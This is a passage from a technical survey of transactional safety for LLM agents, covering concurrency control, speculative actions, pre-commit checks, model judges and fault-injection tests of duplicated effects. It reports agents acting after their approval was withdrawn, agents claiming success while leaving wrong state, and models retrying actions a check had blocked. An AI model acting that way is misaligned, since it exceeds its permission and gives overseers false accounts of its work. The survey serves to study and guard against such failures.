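| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 | 79% | 63% |
| Locks with an undo log | 0 | 70% | 24% |
| Saga | 400 | 68% | 24% |
| Checkpoint-replay | 200 | 63% | 25% |
| No protection | 500 | 67% | 17% |

The top four methods in the combined test are statistically tied. When a real model replaced the planning pause, try-confirm-cancel had 28 clean runs out of 30 and Atomix had 27. In each of these tests, at least one older method does about as well as Atomix, though not always the same one. Checkpoint-replay ties with Atomix on recovery but releases invalid emails, and optimistic concurrency control ties with it on contention but cannot hold an email back.

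Try-confirm-cancel ties with Atomix on emails and in the combined test, and Atomix's advantage over it is mainly convenience. An Atomix adapter takes about 17 lines of code per tool, compared with about 50 for try-confirm-cancel and about 30 for locks with an undo log. However, Atomix's shared runtime is larger, at 500 lines compared with 115 and 168 for the other two. For the prototype's 20 tools, the totals are about 840 lines for Atomix, 1,115 for try-confirm-cancel and 768 for locks with an undo log. A team that can reuse the existing runtime saves more, because it writes only the adapters.

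A separate synthetic test used 2 to 16 speculative branches, with 200 trials for each number of branches. With Atomix, losing branches left no lasting changes in files, database rows or mailboxes. Locks with an undo log did equally well. Sagas and optimistic concurrency control allowed losing branches to send emails, as did try-confirm-cancel when its developers had connected it only to the database. The branches were scripted alternatives with a known winner, so the test provides little evidence about how many branches a real agent should try or how it should choose between them.

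### Guessing the next action

An agent normally waits for a tool or a model to answer before it does anything else. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) use this waiting time in *Speculative Actions*. While a slow but authoritative "actor" (a large model, an outside service or a person) works on its answer, a faster "speculator" guesses the answer. For each guess, the runtime works out which call would come next and starts it.

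When the real answer arrives, it determines the real next call. If the runtime has already started that call, it uses the result. Otherwise it ignores the early calls and proceeds as usual. The agent should therefore take the same path as it would without guessing, but sooner.

In the chess experiment, while one player's model reasons at length about a move, the other player's runtime uses the same model with less reasoning to predict up to three likely moves and begins analysing a reply to each. If the first player makes a predicted move, analysis of the reply is already under way.

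For a long task, Ye and colleagues derive the expected running time as a fraction of the time without guessing:

1 − [p / (1 + p)] × [α / (α + β)]

Here p is the probability that at least one guess leads to the right next call, and α and β are the speeds of the speculator and the actor, in answers per second. If p is one half and the speculator is four times as fast as the actor, the saving is 1/3 × 4/5, or about 27%. Even perfect, instant guesses save only 50%, because the method makes no new guess while a correctly guessed call is running, so it can shorten at most every second step.

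The extra calls cost money. In the same example, three different guesses per step would use about 173% more tokens, according to the paper's cost formula. To reduce the cost, Ye and colleagues estimate how likely each guess is to be right and pursue only the promising ones. In chess, pursuing only guesses with an estimated chance above 50% saved more time and used fewer extra tokens than always pursuing one guess.

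| Task | Guesses | Correct predictions | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1 | 31.3% | 11.8% |
| Chess | 2 | 41.3% | 15.0% |
| Chess | 3 | 54.7% | 19.5% |
| τ-bench retail | Varies | 22–38% | Not reported |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several Wikipedia searches) | 3 | Up to 46% | Not reported |

The chess figures are averages over five runs of 30 steps. If the guesses were independent, as the formula for p assumes, three guesses with a 31.3% chance each would include the right one 68% of the time. The measured rate was 54.7%, so a developer who relied on the formula would overestimate the benefit of extra guesses. Correct predictions also save little time when the next position needs hardly any thought.

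This works only if a wrong guess does no harm. Ye and colleagues require that the early calls either have no visible side effects or be reversible, and they warn against guessing at actions such as deleting records or placing orders. For example, an agent can safely look up whether a customer may return an item, but it should not start the return on a guess. They also accept repairing a wrong action afterward, such as by issuing a refund, which is a weaker standard because the refund itself may fail.

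*Speculate with Memory* (2026), a later system, applies a stricter rule and starts a predicted action early only if its type is on a fixed list of read-only operations. A wrong guess therefore leaves little to clean up, but the runtime saves no time on the writes and payments that most need protection.

Ye and colleagues also tested a case where guesses take effect before the actor has confirmed them. A fast model adjusted a Linux scheduling setting every second, and a slower model overwrote its choice every 10 to 15 seconds. Over a 20-second test, the 95th-percentile response time averaged 37.93 milliseconds with both models and 54.00 with the slow model alone. A bad setting still slows down real programs until the next correction, which is tolerable for a scheduler, but the same scheme would be dangerous for a bank transfer.

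Newer work tries to improve the guesses. *SPORK* (2026) has the running model predict its own next call from its current state, without a second model. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) trains an agent to predict its own next call, because a separate model may predict a sensible call that the agent would not make.

Better predictions do not always save more time. *AOSpec* (2026) points out that a few slow calls account for most of the time spent on tools, so a runtime can predict many quick calls correctly and gain little. Guessing several steps ahead could save more time, but with ordinary methods every guess in the chain has to be right.

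*LEAP* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.58 times on 40 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The speed-up fell to 1.41 times when each tool call took two seconds longer and to 1.20 times when each took five seconds longer, which suggests that the method mainly reduces the time spent running the model. In two paired comparisons, the speculative agent solved 22 tasks in one and 27 in the other, while the ordinary agent solved 22 in each.

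### Running ahead of the log

A runtime can also speculate that nothing will crash. Durable-execution systems usually wait for each step's record to reach stable storage before they start the next step. *Distributed Speculative Execution for Resilient Cloud Applications* (Li, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) presents libDSE, which starts the next step without waiting. Like Strom and Yemini's method from the 1980s, it holds back only output to the outside world until the work that output depends on is durable.

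Suppose a workflow reserves a hotel, a flight and a car through three services that use libDSE. The services save their records in the background, and the workflow waits for them to finish only before sending the customer a confirmation. If the flight service crashes before saving its reservation, a coordinator works out which other services have acted on the lost reservation and returns them all to a consistent earlier state. The workflow then continues from there. The customer has not yet received a confirmation, so none has to be withdrawn.

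On a travel workflow with up to ten services, libDSE reduced latency about tenfold for the longest chains. In a test of distributed transactions with simulated failures, it raised the overall share of aborted transactions by 0.3% compared with a conventional version that had no failures. libDSE assumes that a step will finish without a crash, which is much safer than guessing an agent's next action because most steps do finish.

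The services in these tests could roll back because their developers had built them on libDSE, but an airline's own booking system could not. For an outside service such as payment, the developer inserts a barrier, which makes the workflow wait until everything the payment depends on is durable. The workflow loses the time advantage at that point, but no payment is based on work that a crash could erase.

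Li and colleagues expect negligible benefit from skipping the wait for a record to be saved in compute-heavy work such as agentic exploration. If saving the record takes 10 milliseconds and the model's next answer takes 10 seconds, skipping the wait saves about 0.1% of the time. There is therefore little reason for an agent runtime to give up the simpler rule of logging before acting.

### Agents that change the same live system

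Slow models also leave more time for agents to interfere with one another. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures usually blamed on poor communication between agents are really concurrency errors. Lyu and colleagues measured one such error on a Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to create a trial copy of one of these services. A made its list of services before B's copy existed, and B read the faulty version before A repaired it. Both agents reported success, but the cluster was left with a copy of the faulty version. The two agents never changed the same object, so giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the error.

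The CoAgent runtime fixes an order for the agents at the start. If A comes before B and changes something that B has already read, CoAgent notifies B. B's model decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected part of its work, in this case the software version of the copy. If two changes reach the cluster in the wrong order, CoAgent itself undoes and reapplies them. It delays an irreversible call until every agent earlier in the order has committed.

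| Method | Time for this task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Correct |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locks | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Optimistic concurrency control | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Correct |

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials each. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as running the agents in turn and used 1.15 times as many tokens. Its correctness was about 5% lower because, in five of the 100 trials, agents misjudged whether a notification mattered. Locks gave almost no speed-up, and optimistic concurrency control was slower than running the agents in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs to produce conflicts, so these figures do not measure how often agents interfere in ordinary work.

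Optimistic concurrency control did much better in the Atomix tests, probably because planning there took less than a second. In the Kubernetes example, restarting agent B discarded about 32 seconds of work. Atomix also aborts and retries after a stale read, so it may well have the same problem on long tasks. Lyu and colleagues also object that Atomix's checks cover one phase of an agent's work at a time, so an agent may still rely on something it read in an earlier transaction and kept in its context.

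CoAgent's guarantee depends on the model's judgement, but the checks described in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* do not. Khan wrote detectors for four anomalies and used the program verifier Verus to prove that each detector matches its anomaly's formal definition. The definition of one anomaly, in which an action depends on another that the runtime has since aborted, is deliberately broad, so its detector can raise false alarms.

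One of the anomalies is stale generation. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it prepares a flight booking, the user moves the trip to 21 June, and the agent then commits a booking for the old date. In tests with GPT-4o, stale generation appeared in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three workloads, although Khan had designed the two extreme workloads to produce those results. A version check at commit added about 8% to token use on one workload and no clear overhead on the others. Locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

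The proofs apply to records in the agents' shared memory. Khan's model assumes that all of an operation's changes to that memory become visible at the same moment. It makes no such assumption about emails, payments or bookings the agent makes during the operation. If the agent contacts the airline before it commits, the runtime can still reject its outdated update to the trip record, but the airline has already booked 14 June. The shared memory then shows the right date and has no record of the wrong flight.

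## Experiments on the check made before commit

A database can commit a transaction correctly even if the transaction makes the wrong changes. If an agent misreads a request for 10 laptops and orders 100, the database can save the whole order, keep it separate from other transactions and preserve it through a power failure. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of MySQL transaction, each five times with an extra write and five times with a missing one. MySQL committed all 80, because it had no information about which changes were intended.

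A check before commit can catch some of these mistakes if it has something to compare the change with, such as the current records or a statement of what someone approved.

### Changes that matter and changes that don't

An agent's information can go out of date before it acts, as with the free hour in the shared calendar, and waiting for a manager's approval can extend the delay to hours. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that an attacker can exploit this delay, a weakness that security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Atomix aborts a transaction if anything the agent read has changed, but many changes are irrelevant to the action.

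*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, gives the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to £90 before the refund goes out, but not if it falls to £50. The record gets a new version number in both cases, so the version number alone doesn't show whether the refund is still allowed.

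*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares checks made before commit. Its test program, ShiftGuard, covers sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. It replays the same proposed action after harmful and harmless changes, with a different check each time.

One of the operations promotes a snapshot, making a saved copy of a dataset the official one. The agent has read version 17 of the snapshot's record, which shows that the snapshot passed validation and that policy allows its promotion.

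| Change before the promotion | Block if anything changed | Block if this record's version changed | Block if a required fact is no longer true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Validation now fails; record becomes version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field changes; record becomes version 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Another program writes a monitoring note elsewhere; record stays at version 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

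Each of these checks is part of the database statement that makes the change, so no other update to the record can happen between the check and the change. Zheng and colleagues also tried running a check as a separate step just before the write. In the main test on a PostgreSQL database, a second program made its change at the worst possible moment for each method.

| Method | Unsafe writes after 1,600 harmful changes | Writes blocked after 1,600 harmless changes | Median time |
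| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 1,600 | 0 | 0.22 ms |
| Check of the facts in a separate step | 1,600 | 0 | 0.30 ms |
| Block if anything changed | 0 | 1,600 | 0.13 ms |
| Block if the record's version changed | 0 | 1,280 | 0.10 ms |
| Check of the facts as part of the write | 0 | 0 | 0.19 ms |

The separate check was useless here because the harmful change always came just after it. When changes came at random times, the check let through at most 0.2% of attempts, because the gap between the check and the commit was so short. A runtime that checks the facts and then waits for a person's approval would leave a much longer gap.

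The version check blocked 80% of the harmless cases because Zheng and colleagues designed 80% of the harmless changes to touch the record itself. In practice, the figure depends on how often other programs make irrelevant updates to the same record. In the test with random timing and sixteen busy programs, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of changes were harmless, and 45.5% when 70% were.

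The fact check's perfect score also depended on someone having written down the right facts for each operation. Zheng and colleagues then tried five hazards that the written conditions did not cover, including one in which another program had already promoted a newer snapshot of the same dataset. The fact check allowed all five unsafe actions. The version check is blunt, but it can catch a problem that nobody thought of. It stopped three of the five actions because those hazards happened to change the record.

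Both checks missed the two hazards in which another program changed a different table. For example, an agent may delete an unused file while another program is adding a reference to it. Adding the condition "no references exist" to the deletion prevented the error only if the reference was committed before the deletion began. If the two operations overlapped, both programs had to lock the file's record first. Locking added about 0.2 milliseconds, but every program that creates references has to take the same lock.

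The Huawei paper's system, ATR, records the conditions behind a decision and rechecks only those that a change affects. In its tests, ATR never replanned in the 84,000 safe runs, while a rule that replanned after every version change did so in all of them. The full set of 210,000 runs repeats 15 cases with handwritten conditions and no language model. The tests therefore show that ATR applies its conditions correctly, but not that developers or models can write complete ones.

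A version check is safe only if the runtime remembers which version the agent read. In ShiftGuard's experiments, unsafe writes occurred in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the version number itself. Suppose the model has read version 17 but reports 18. If validation then fails and the record becomes version 18, the numbers match and the promotion goes ahead. Phi-4-mini, a small model, misstated the version in 43.7% of its proposals, while models that copied it accurately caused few or no unsafe writes.

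The content of a refusal also affected what the agent did next. Models tried the same unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases when Zheng and colleagues told them only that the version had changed and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the models were given the current record and the exact condition that had failed. The check still has to block these remaining attempts.

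### Comparing the actual changes with the approved ones

A valid command based on current facts can still have an unexpected result. Databases can contain triggers, code that runs automatically when certain data changes. In the main example from Zhang and colleagues, an application approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". When the agent's command makes this change, a trigger also inserts a notification that nobody approved. The notification appears nowhere in the command, and the database reports success.

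Their runtime, EffectMatch, looks at the changes before they become permanent.

1. The application lists the approved changes in advance, based on the task, the current data and its business rules. In this case the list contains one update to an invoice and no new notifications. EffectMatch ties the approval to the current state and to a single execution.
2. EffectMatch checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it finds a route that it can neither observe nor block, it refuses to run the command.
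3. The database runs the command inside a transaction and holds the transaction open. Audit code records every write, including those made by other triggers.
4. EffectMatch compares the two lists. It finds the approved update and an unapproved insertion, so it rolls back both. The invoice is still pending and there is no notification.
5. If the lists had matched, EffectMatch would have issued a one-use permit for that particular held transaction, repeated its checks and committed.

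The permit is tied to the checked result, which stops anyone from swapping the result after the check. In one test, EffectMatch approved an invoice marked "paid", and the researchers then substituted a version marked "cancelled". The substitute went through in all 20 runs when the permit was not tied to the checked result, and in none when it was.

EffectMatch also saves its decision where later processes can read it. Otherwise a second agent might see that the command returned success and start reconciling an invoice that is still unpaid.

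Zhang and colleagues compared EffectMatch with direct execution and with an existing safeguard. For the database tasks, the safeguard was a set of rules that inspected the command. For the business tasks, which covered shopping, customer support and travel, the safeguard discarded the work if any tool reported an error. The table shows how many wrong results each method committed after the researchers introduced faults.

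| Tasks | Direct execution | Existing safeguard | EffectMatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 database tasks | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| 12 business tasks | 117 | 117 | 0 |
| 206 business tasks | 492 | 276 | 0 |

EffectMatch also committed every correct result in these tests. The safeguard that reacts to tool errors discarded 21 of 618 correct results on the larger set, because the agents had met an error midway and recovered. EffectMatch also accepts harmless repeated calls because it compares results. When the researchers duplicated a call in the 12 business tasks, 27 of 36 runs still ended in the approved state, and EffectMatch committed them.

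The hard part is knowing the right result in advance. An application can easily list the effects of paying an invoice, but listing those of "tidy up the customer database" would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues worked out the approved changes independently for only 15 tasks. For the 206-task test, they used the saved results of earlier correct runs, so that test shows that EffectMatch can detect a deviation from a known answer. They acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction could also reject the extra write if it had the same list of approved changes and complete record of changes made.

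On 18 business tasks, EffectMatch added a median of 1.08 milliseconds. Checking the routes in step 2 increased the time for a PostgreSQL operation from about 13 to 29 milliseconds. The locks might slow a busier database more, because EffectMatch locks the tables it monitors from when it first reads the data until the transaction ends.

The method also needs a system that can hold a change for inspection. If an outside service applies each request immediately, EffectMatch can only limit what the request contains and check the result afterwards. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 altered titles and stopped the work that depended on them, but the altered titles stayed in place.

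### Evidence, policy and permission

An agent may lose the right to act even when the records are unchanged and the result is exactly as planned. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that prepares a software release, but the owner then withdraws approval. A version check still passes because the software has not changed.

In tests with coding agents, a service that checked only the software published all twelve releases whose approval the owner had withdrawn. A service that also checked the approval, in the same step as publication, published none. In eleven of twelve such cases where the agents had no warning of the withdrawal, they then released the software to a test environment for which they had separate permission. Agents rarely noticed a withdrawal unless they were told. In another set of tasks, five models mostly went ahead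 without valid permission even when they could look up its status.

The check must also test the parts of a justification together. Suppose one approval covers version 7 of a support ticket and another covers version 8. The ticket is now at version 8, but the owner has withdrawn the approval for that version. A check that tests each part separately might find a live approval and a current version number and allow the change, although no live approval covers version 8.

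*When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends this idea to everything the agent relied on. In the paper's example, an agent places an order after reading the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the spending policy and a manager's approval. The issuer can revoke the certificate without changing its text, so the runtime has to check both that the text is unchanged and that the certificate still applies.

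The strict form of the guarantee is called cognitive serializability. As in an ordinary serializable database, the committed transactions must be equivalent to running them one after another. Every input the agent received through the runtime must also be still valid and unchanged at a single moment, and remain so until the commit is durable. The guarantee does not cover facts the model learned in training, because the runtime has no record of them.

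A weaker form of the check lets some inputs change if the proposed action still satisfies the current rules. The runtime must then check all the current values together. Suppose an agent proposes to order 60 units when 20 already count towards a limit of 100. The order is still allowed if the 20 rises to 35, making the total 95, or if the limit falls to 80, which equals the original total. If both change, the total of 95 exceeds the limit of 80, and checking each change separately could miss this.

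The weaker form does not show that the agent would make the same choice again. For example, an agent may have picked a supplier because it was the cheapest, and a rival may have cut its price since. The order still passes if it is within budget and policy, unless the rules require the cheapest supplier.

For facts held outside the database, the runtime needs a guarantee that they will not change during the commit. For example, an approval service can reserve an approval for one action until it receives the transaction's outcome. An expiry date is not enough, because the issuer may withdraw the approval earlier. He and Yu require the runtime to reject the action if it can't get a suitable guarantee. Many existing services would have to add support for such guarantees.

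He and Yu tested a prototype on 28 scripted sequences of events, 100 times each, including revoked approvals, altered requests and lost replies. An ordinary serializable database committed every order whose approval was no longer valid. He and Yu report that their prototype handled all 28 sequences as specified, but they contradict themselves about one. In that sequence, the existing total is 45, the limit is 80 and the new order is 60. They correctly treat this as a violation in their theory section, since the sum is 105, but report in their results section that the weaker check accepted the order in every run because 60 + 45 ≤ 80 "holds". This may be a misprint, but as published it undermines the claim that the prototype admitted nothing invalid.

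The check added 3.22 milliseconds on average, compared with the 1.4 seconds the simulated agents spent reasoning. When inputs changed in 20% of transactions, the strict form of the check let 80.1% of all transactions commit and the weaker form 92.8%. The difference depends on how many of the artificial changes left an order acceptable, so it doesn't predict how many orders a real company would save.

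### A model as the checker

Many agent tasks have no list of approved changes and no simple condition to test. A data-analysis agent, for example, has to decide which rows to exclude and which formula to use. *Agentic Transaction* describes ACID-Agent, a system for such work that divides a task into rounds. In each round, the agent explores the data, runs code and validates the result. If validation fails, the system discards the round's changes and retries the round up to twice.

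Validation combines error messages and a model's review with a measure of confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the confidence is

exp[(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a confidence of 0.6.

ACID-Agent calculates a model's confidence in important parts of the code with and without the findings from exploration. For example, if the agent has found that a weather file uses −999 for missing readings, and its code removes those rows, the line that does so should be much more probable when the finding is included in the model's input. If the finding makes little difference, the code may not be based on the evidence, and the system retries. A second comparison tests whether the evidence supports the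 agent's decision better than the alternatives it explored. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, is used for the calculation because the large models' services do not provide token probabilities.

On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code, a general coding agent, scored 64.0% when both used the same Qwen model. With GLM-5.2 the gap was smaller (77.4% to 74.2%), and ACID-Agent cost about five times as much per task. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps could affect later ones, which supports discarding failed steps. No experiment removed only the confidence check, so its share of the improvement is unknown. KramaBench scores answers to questions about data and does not count harmful actions that the check let through.

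A more basic weakness is that the measure tests whether code fits the agent's findings, so code based on a misunderstanding of the file can pass. A model's stated confidence seems to be even less useful. In ShiftGuard's tests, it separated safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance. The models had little chance of doing better because they didn't know that the records had changed.

A second model may make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

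*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar overlap between two different kinds of grading model. These studies concern exam questions and grading, so the overlap may be larger or smaller when a model reviews an agent's payment. Still, they give a reason not to multiply error rates. If an agent and its reviewer each err in 10% of cases, they err together in 1% only if their mistakes are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that looking for disagreement between models can't reveal a consistent shared error, because such an error produces no contradiction.

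### What rules and models can guarantee

A rule can provably prevent an action that breaks its condition from committing if the condition is part of the write itself, every relevant change affects the data the condition tests, and no write can bypass it. The proof does not cover conditions that nobody wrote. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), eight rules for reviewing agents' work caught every fault of four types and none of two others. Another rule caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types, but it also flagged 27 of 47 acceptable runs by real agents.

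A model can judge cases that no rule covers, but its measured error rate may change with new tasks or a determined attacker. On attacks where the intention mattered more than the wording, *AgentTrust* (2026) reports 48.1% accuracy for fixed rules and about 84% to 85% for four model judges. An earlier paper with the same main title, *AgentTrust* (2026), found that adding a model to the rules raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.0% on its own benchmark. The model also took about 1.6 seconds per call, compared with 2 milliseconds for the rules.

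*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends using a model for questions of meaning but giving fixed rules the final authority, so that the model cannot approve what a rule has rejected. In the LogAct experiment, however, a model-based voter could override the rules, which let the agent finish far more legitimate tasks. Giving rules the final authority makes more sense for conditions that should have no exceptions, such as a spending limit, while letting a model override them suits rules that are only rough signs of danger.

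Neither kind of check can distinguish cases that look identical to it, such as the encoded key and the build identifier in Cordon's example. He and Yu prove this limit formally, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with 38 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same proposal, but one would cause a hidden extra change. GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewing only the proposals, approved 8 of the 38 harmless cases and therefore their 8 harmful counterparts. Comparing the changes after execution distinguished the tasks in all 38 pairs.

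## Fault-injection experiments on actions with unknown outcomes

A check before commit can stop a bad call, but it can't help once a call has been sent and no clear answer has come back. To study what agents do then, researchers inject faults by making a simulated service fail at a chosen call, and record what follows. The largest such experiment is by Li at Microsoft, who also wrote the two proofs about late commits and idempotency keys. It uses LIMBO, a test environment that Li built.

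### LIMBO's services, faults and ledger

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Billing and one of the social platforms accept idempotency keys, but email does not. A sent email can take two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, and one social platform has no way to list posts. An agent that is unsure of an outcome can wait or ask a simulated operator, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. The agent ends each task with a report that lists any operation whose outcome it considers uncertain.

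There are twelve kinds of task, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. Each instruction ends with a request that every action happen exactly once. An episode is one run of one task. In a faulted episode, LIMBO attaches one of twelve faults to one particular call.

| What the agent receives | What really happened |
| --- | --- |
| Timeout | The request never executed |
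| Timeout | The request executed, but the reply got lost |
| Timeout | The request executes 90 seconds after the agent sent it |
| Timeout | The request executes between 40 seconds and 2 hours after the agent sent it |
| Server error | The request never executed |
| Server error | The request executed |
| Timeout on a batch | The first half of the batch executed |
| Ordinary success message | The network delivered the request twice, and both copies executed |
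| One of four explicit errors, such as "too many requests" | The request never executed |

A hidden ledger records every effect that occurs. An episode counts as an exactly-once success if all the required effects are present, none happened too many times, and no unrelated record was damaged. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models from five companies, most of them in a simple tool-calling loop and the rest in three production agent programs: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

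### Failures that an agent can settle by looking

The table shows how often agents duplicated an effect in the simple loop. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the averages because a usage quota cut its runs short.

| Fault | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executed, reply lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, server error | 8% | 47% |
| Executed 90 seconds late | 56% | 70–71% |
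| Delivered twice | 74% | 75% |

When only the reply is missing, an agent that checks for the action's effect before retrying will usually find it and move on. Frontier models nearly always checked, but the check misled them when the original request committed late. In one episode, an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a software release on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the latest posts, did not find the announcement, and published it again. It then opened a ticket, emailed the team and reported that the task was complete. Ninety seconds after the first attempt, the original request went through, and the announcement appeared twice. Given the same fault, GPT-6 Astra also checked and found nothing, but it asked the operator instead of publishing again.

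Agents that waited before resending did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute caused a duplicate, mostly on services where new effects are slow to appear. Agents that did not resend the request avoided a duplicate in all but one of 84 episodes.

For double deliveries, eight models of very different ability had almost identical duplicate rates, between 74% and 75%. The rate therefore mainly reflects how many of the writes in LIMBO are unsafe to repeat and accept no idempotency key, rather than differences between models. A test with a different mix of services would have produced a different rate.

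When Li removed the task's instruction to perform each action exactly once, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults where checking can show whether the action happened, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%. Users rarely include such an instruction, so the rates in the table may be too low for ordinary requests.

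They are also rates for episodes in which Li caused a fault. Episodes without one produced no duplicates. Li did not measure how often real services fail in these ways. If one request in 100,000 committed late, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about one duplicate in 180,000 requests. Using only twelve kinds of task also limits the precision, because episodes of the same kind tend to turn out alike. GPT-6 Astra's duplicate rate for late commits was 25%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 42%.

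### How much depends on the model, the program and the service

Li also estimated how much of the variation in duplicates comes from the LLM, the type of fault, the agent program and the tool contract (what the service guarantees about keys, repeats and reading back). A statistical model used these factors to predict whether an episode would contain a duplicate. How much a factor improves the prediction depends on which factors are already included, so Li averaged the improvement over every order in which the factors could be added. A factor's share is its average improvement divided by the total improvement from all four.

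| Factor | Eight models, looking settles it | Eight models, looking cannot | Four programs, looking settles it | Four programs, looking cannot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 53% | 8% | 39% | 2% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% | 42% | 88% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% | 17% | 9% |
| Agent program | – | – | 3% | 0% |

(The four programs are the three production ones and the simple loop. Late commits and double deliveries are the faults that looking cannot settle.)

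The 53% share means that differences between the tested models were the most useful information for predicting which episodes would go wrong, not that a better model would prevent 53% of duplicates. The share depends on what Li chose to compare. The experiment with four programs used only frontier models, which are more alike, and the model's share fell to 39%. The 0% for agent programs means that these four behaved alike, with duplicate rates between 26% and 30%. An agent program could still affect the duplicate rate, since one that attached a key wherever the service accepts one would differ from all four.

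Li did not originally plan to split the faults into two groups. The planned analysis pooled all the faults and attributed 9% to the model, 36% to the contract and 56% to the type of fault. The split is still more useful, because the proofs give an independent reason to expect the two groups to behave differently.

### Misleading checks and hidden retries

Frontier models duplicated 13% of unsafe writes where no check exists, compared with 28% where a check shows the current state and 31% where new effects take time to appear. These rates cover lost replies, server errors, late commits and partial batches. The models asked the operator in 87% of cases where they had no check, but when they had one they trusted its result, even if the request was still on its way.

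That is not a good reason to remove status checks from services, because the 13% comes from a single social platform, and the operator in LIMBO always tells the truth and can see everything. A request that is 90 seconds late has also arrived by the time the operator answers.

Automatic retries did more damage than any decision by a frontier model. Many software libraries resend failed requests without reporting this to the calling program. When Li added a layer that retried timeouts and server errors up to three times, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because the layer duplicated the action each time a reply was lost, before the model received anything. A layer that retried only after "service unavailable" and "too many requests" did no such harm, since in LIMBO those messages always mean that the action was not carried out.

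Li also tested a guard, code that looks for the effect before it lets an identical request through, attaches keys where the service accepts them, and blocks repeats that it can't check. The guard raised the weakest model's exactly-once success rate in that comparison from 59% to 76%. For GPT-6 Sol, however, it raised duplicates on late commits from 50% to 71%. GPT-6 Sol had been told that the guard would check before any repeat, and it then asked the operator in 3% of cases instead of 12%. A runtime that finds an unfinished call in its log should therefore report the outcome to the model as unknown, and should not promise a check that can miss a request in flight.

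Even a perfect check would not have prevented every duplicate. Li gave one version of the guard access to the simulator's hidden state, including requests still in flight. That version reached 87%, and nearly all its remaining duplicates came from double deliveries to services without keys.

### Two minutes, an hour or a key

For late commits, Li compared several waiting times with a modified version of LIMBO in which every unsafe write accepts an idempotency key. Every episode contained a late commit, so the times measure how long it takes to handle one such failure, not how long an ordinary task would take.

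| Method | Success, 90-second delay | Mean time | Success, heavy-tailed delay | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent decides | 39% | 2.9 min | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 60 seconds, then check | 43% | 3.2 min | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 120 seconds, then check | 99% | 3.8 min | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 min | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | – | – | 84% | 49.9 min |
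| Keys on every write, attached by the agent | 91% | 0.9 min | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 93% | 1.5 min | 94% | 1.5 min |

The 60-second and 120-second waits differ in whether the check comes late enough to find a delayed request. The waiting layer counts from when the agent sent the original request and adds the service's documented read lag to the wait. Email has a read lag of 120 seconds, so with a 60-second wait the layer checks at 180 seconds. An email that goes out at 90 seconds doesn't appear in the Sent folder until 210, so the check finds nothing and the agent sends a duplicate. With a 120-second wait, the layer checks at 240 seconds and finds the email. When delays never exceeded 90 seconds, the 120-second wait was more reliable than keys as the agents used them.

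In the heavy-tailed version, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours and was equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. There are about seven and a half doublings, so each holds about 13% of the delays. Extending the wait from one minute to two therefore covers as many extra requests as extending it from one hour to two. A one-hour wait was long enough in 82% of the cases Li drew, and in the others every repeat caused a duplicate. When requests carried a key, the length of the delay made no difference.

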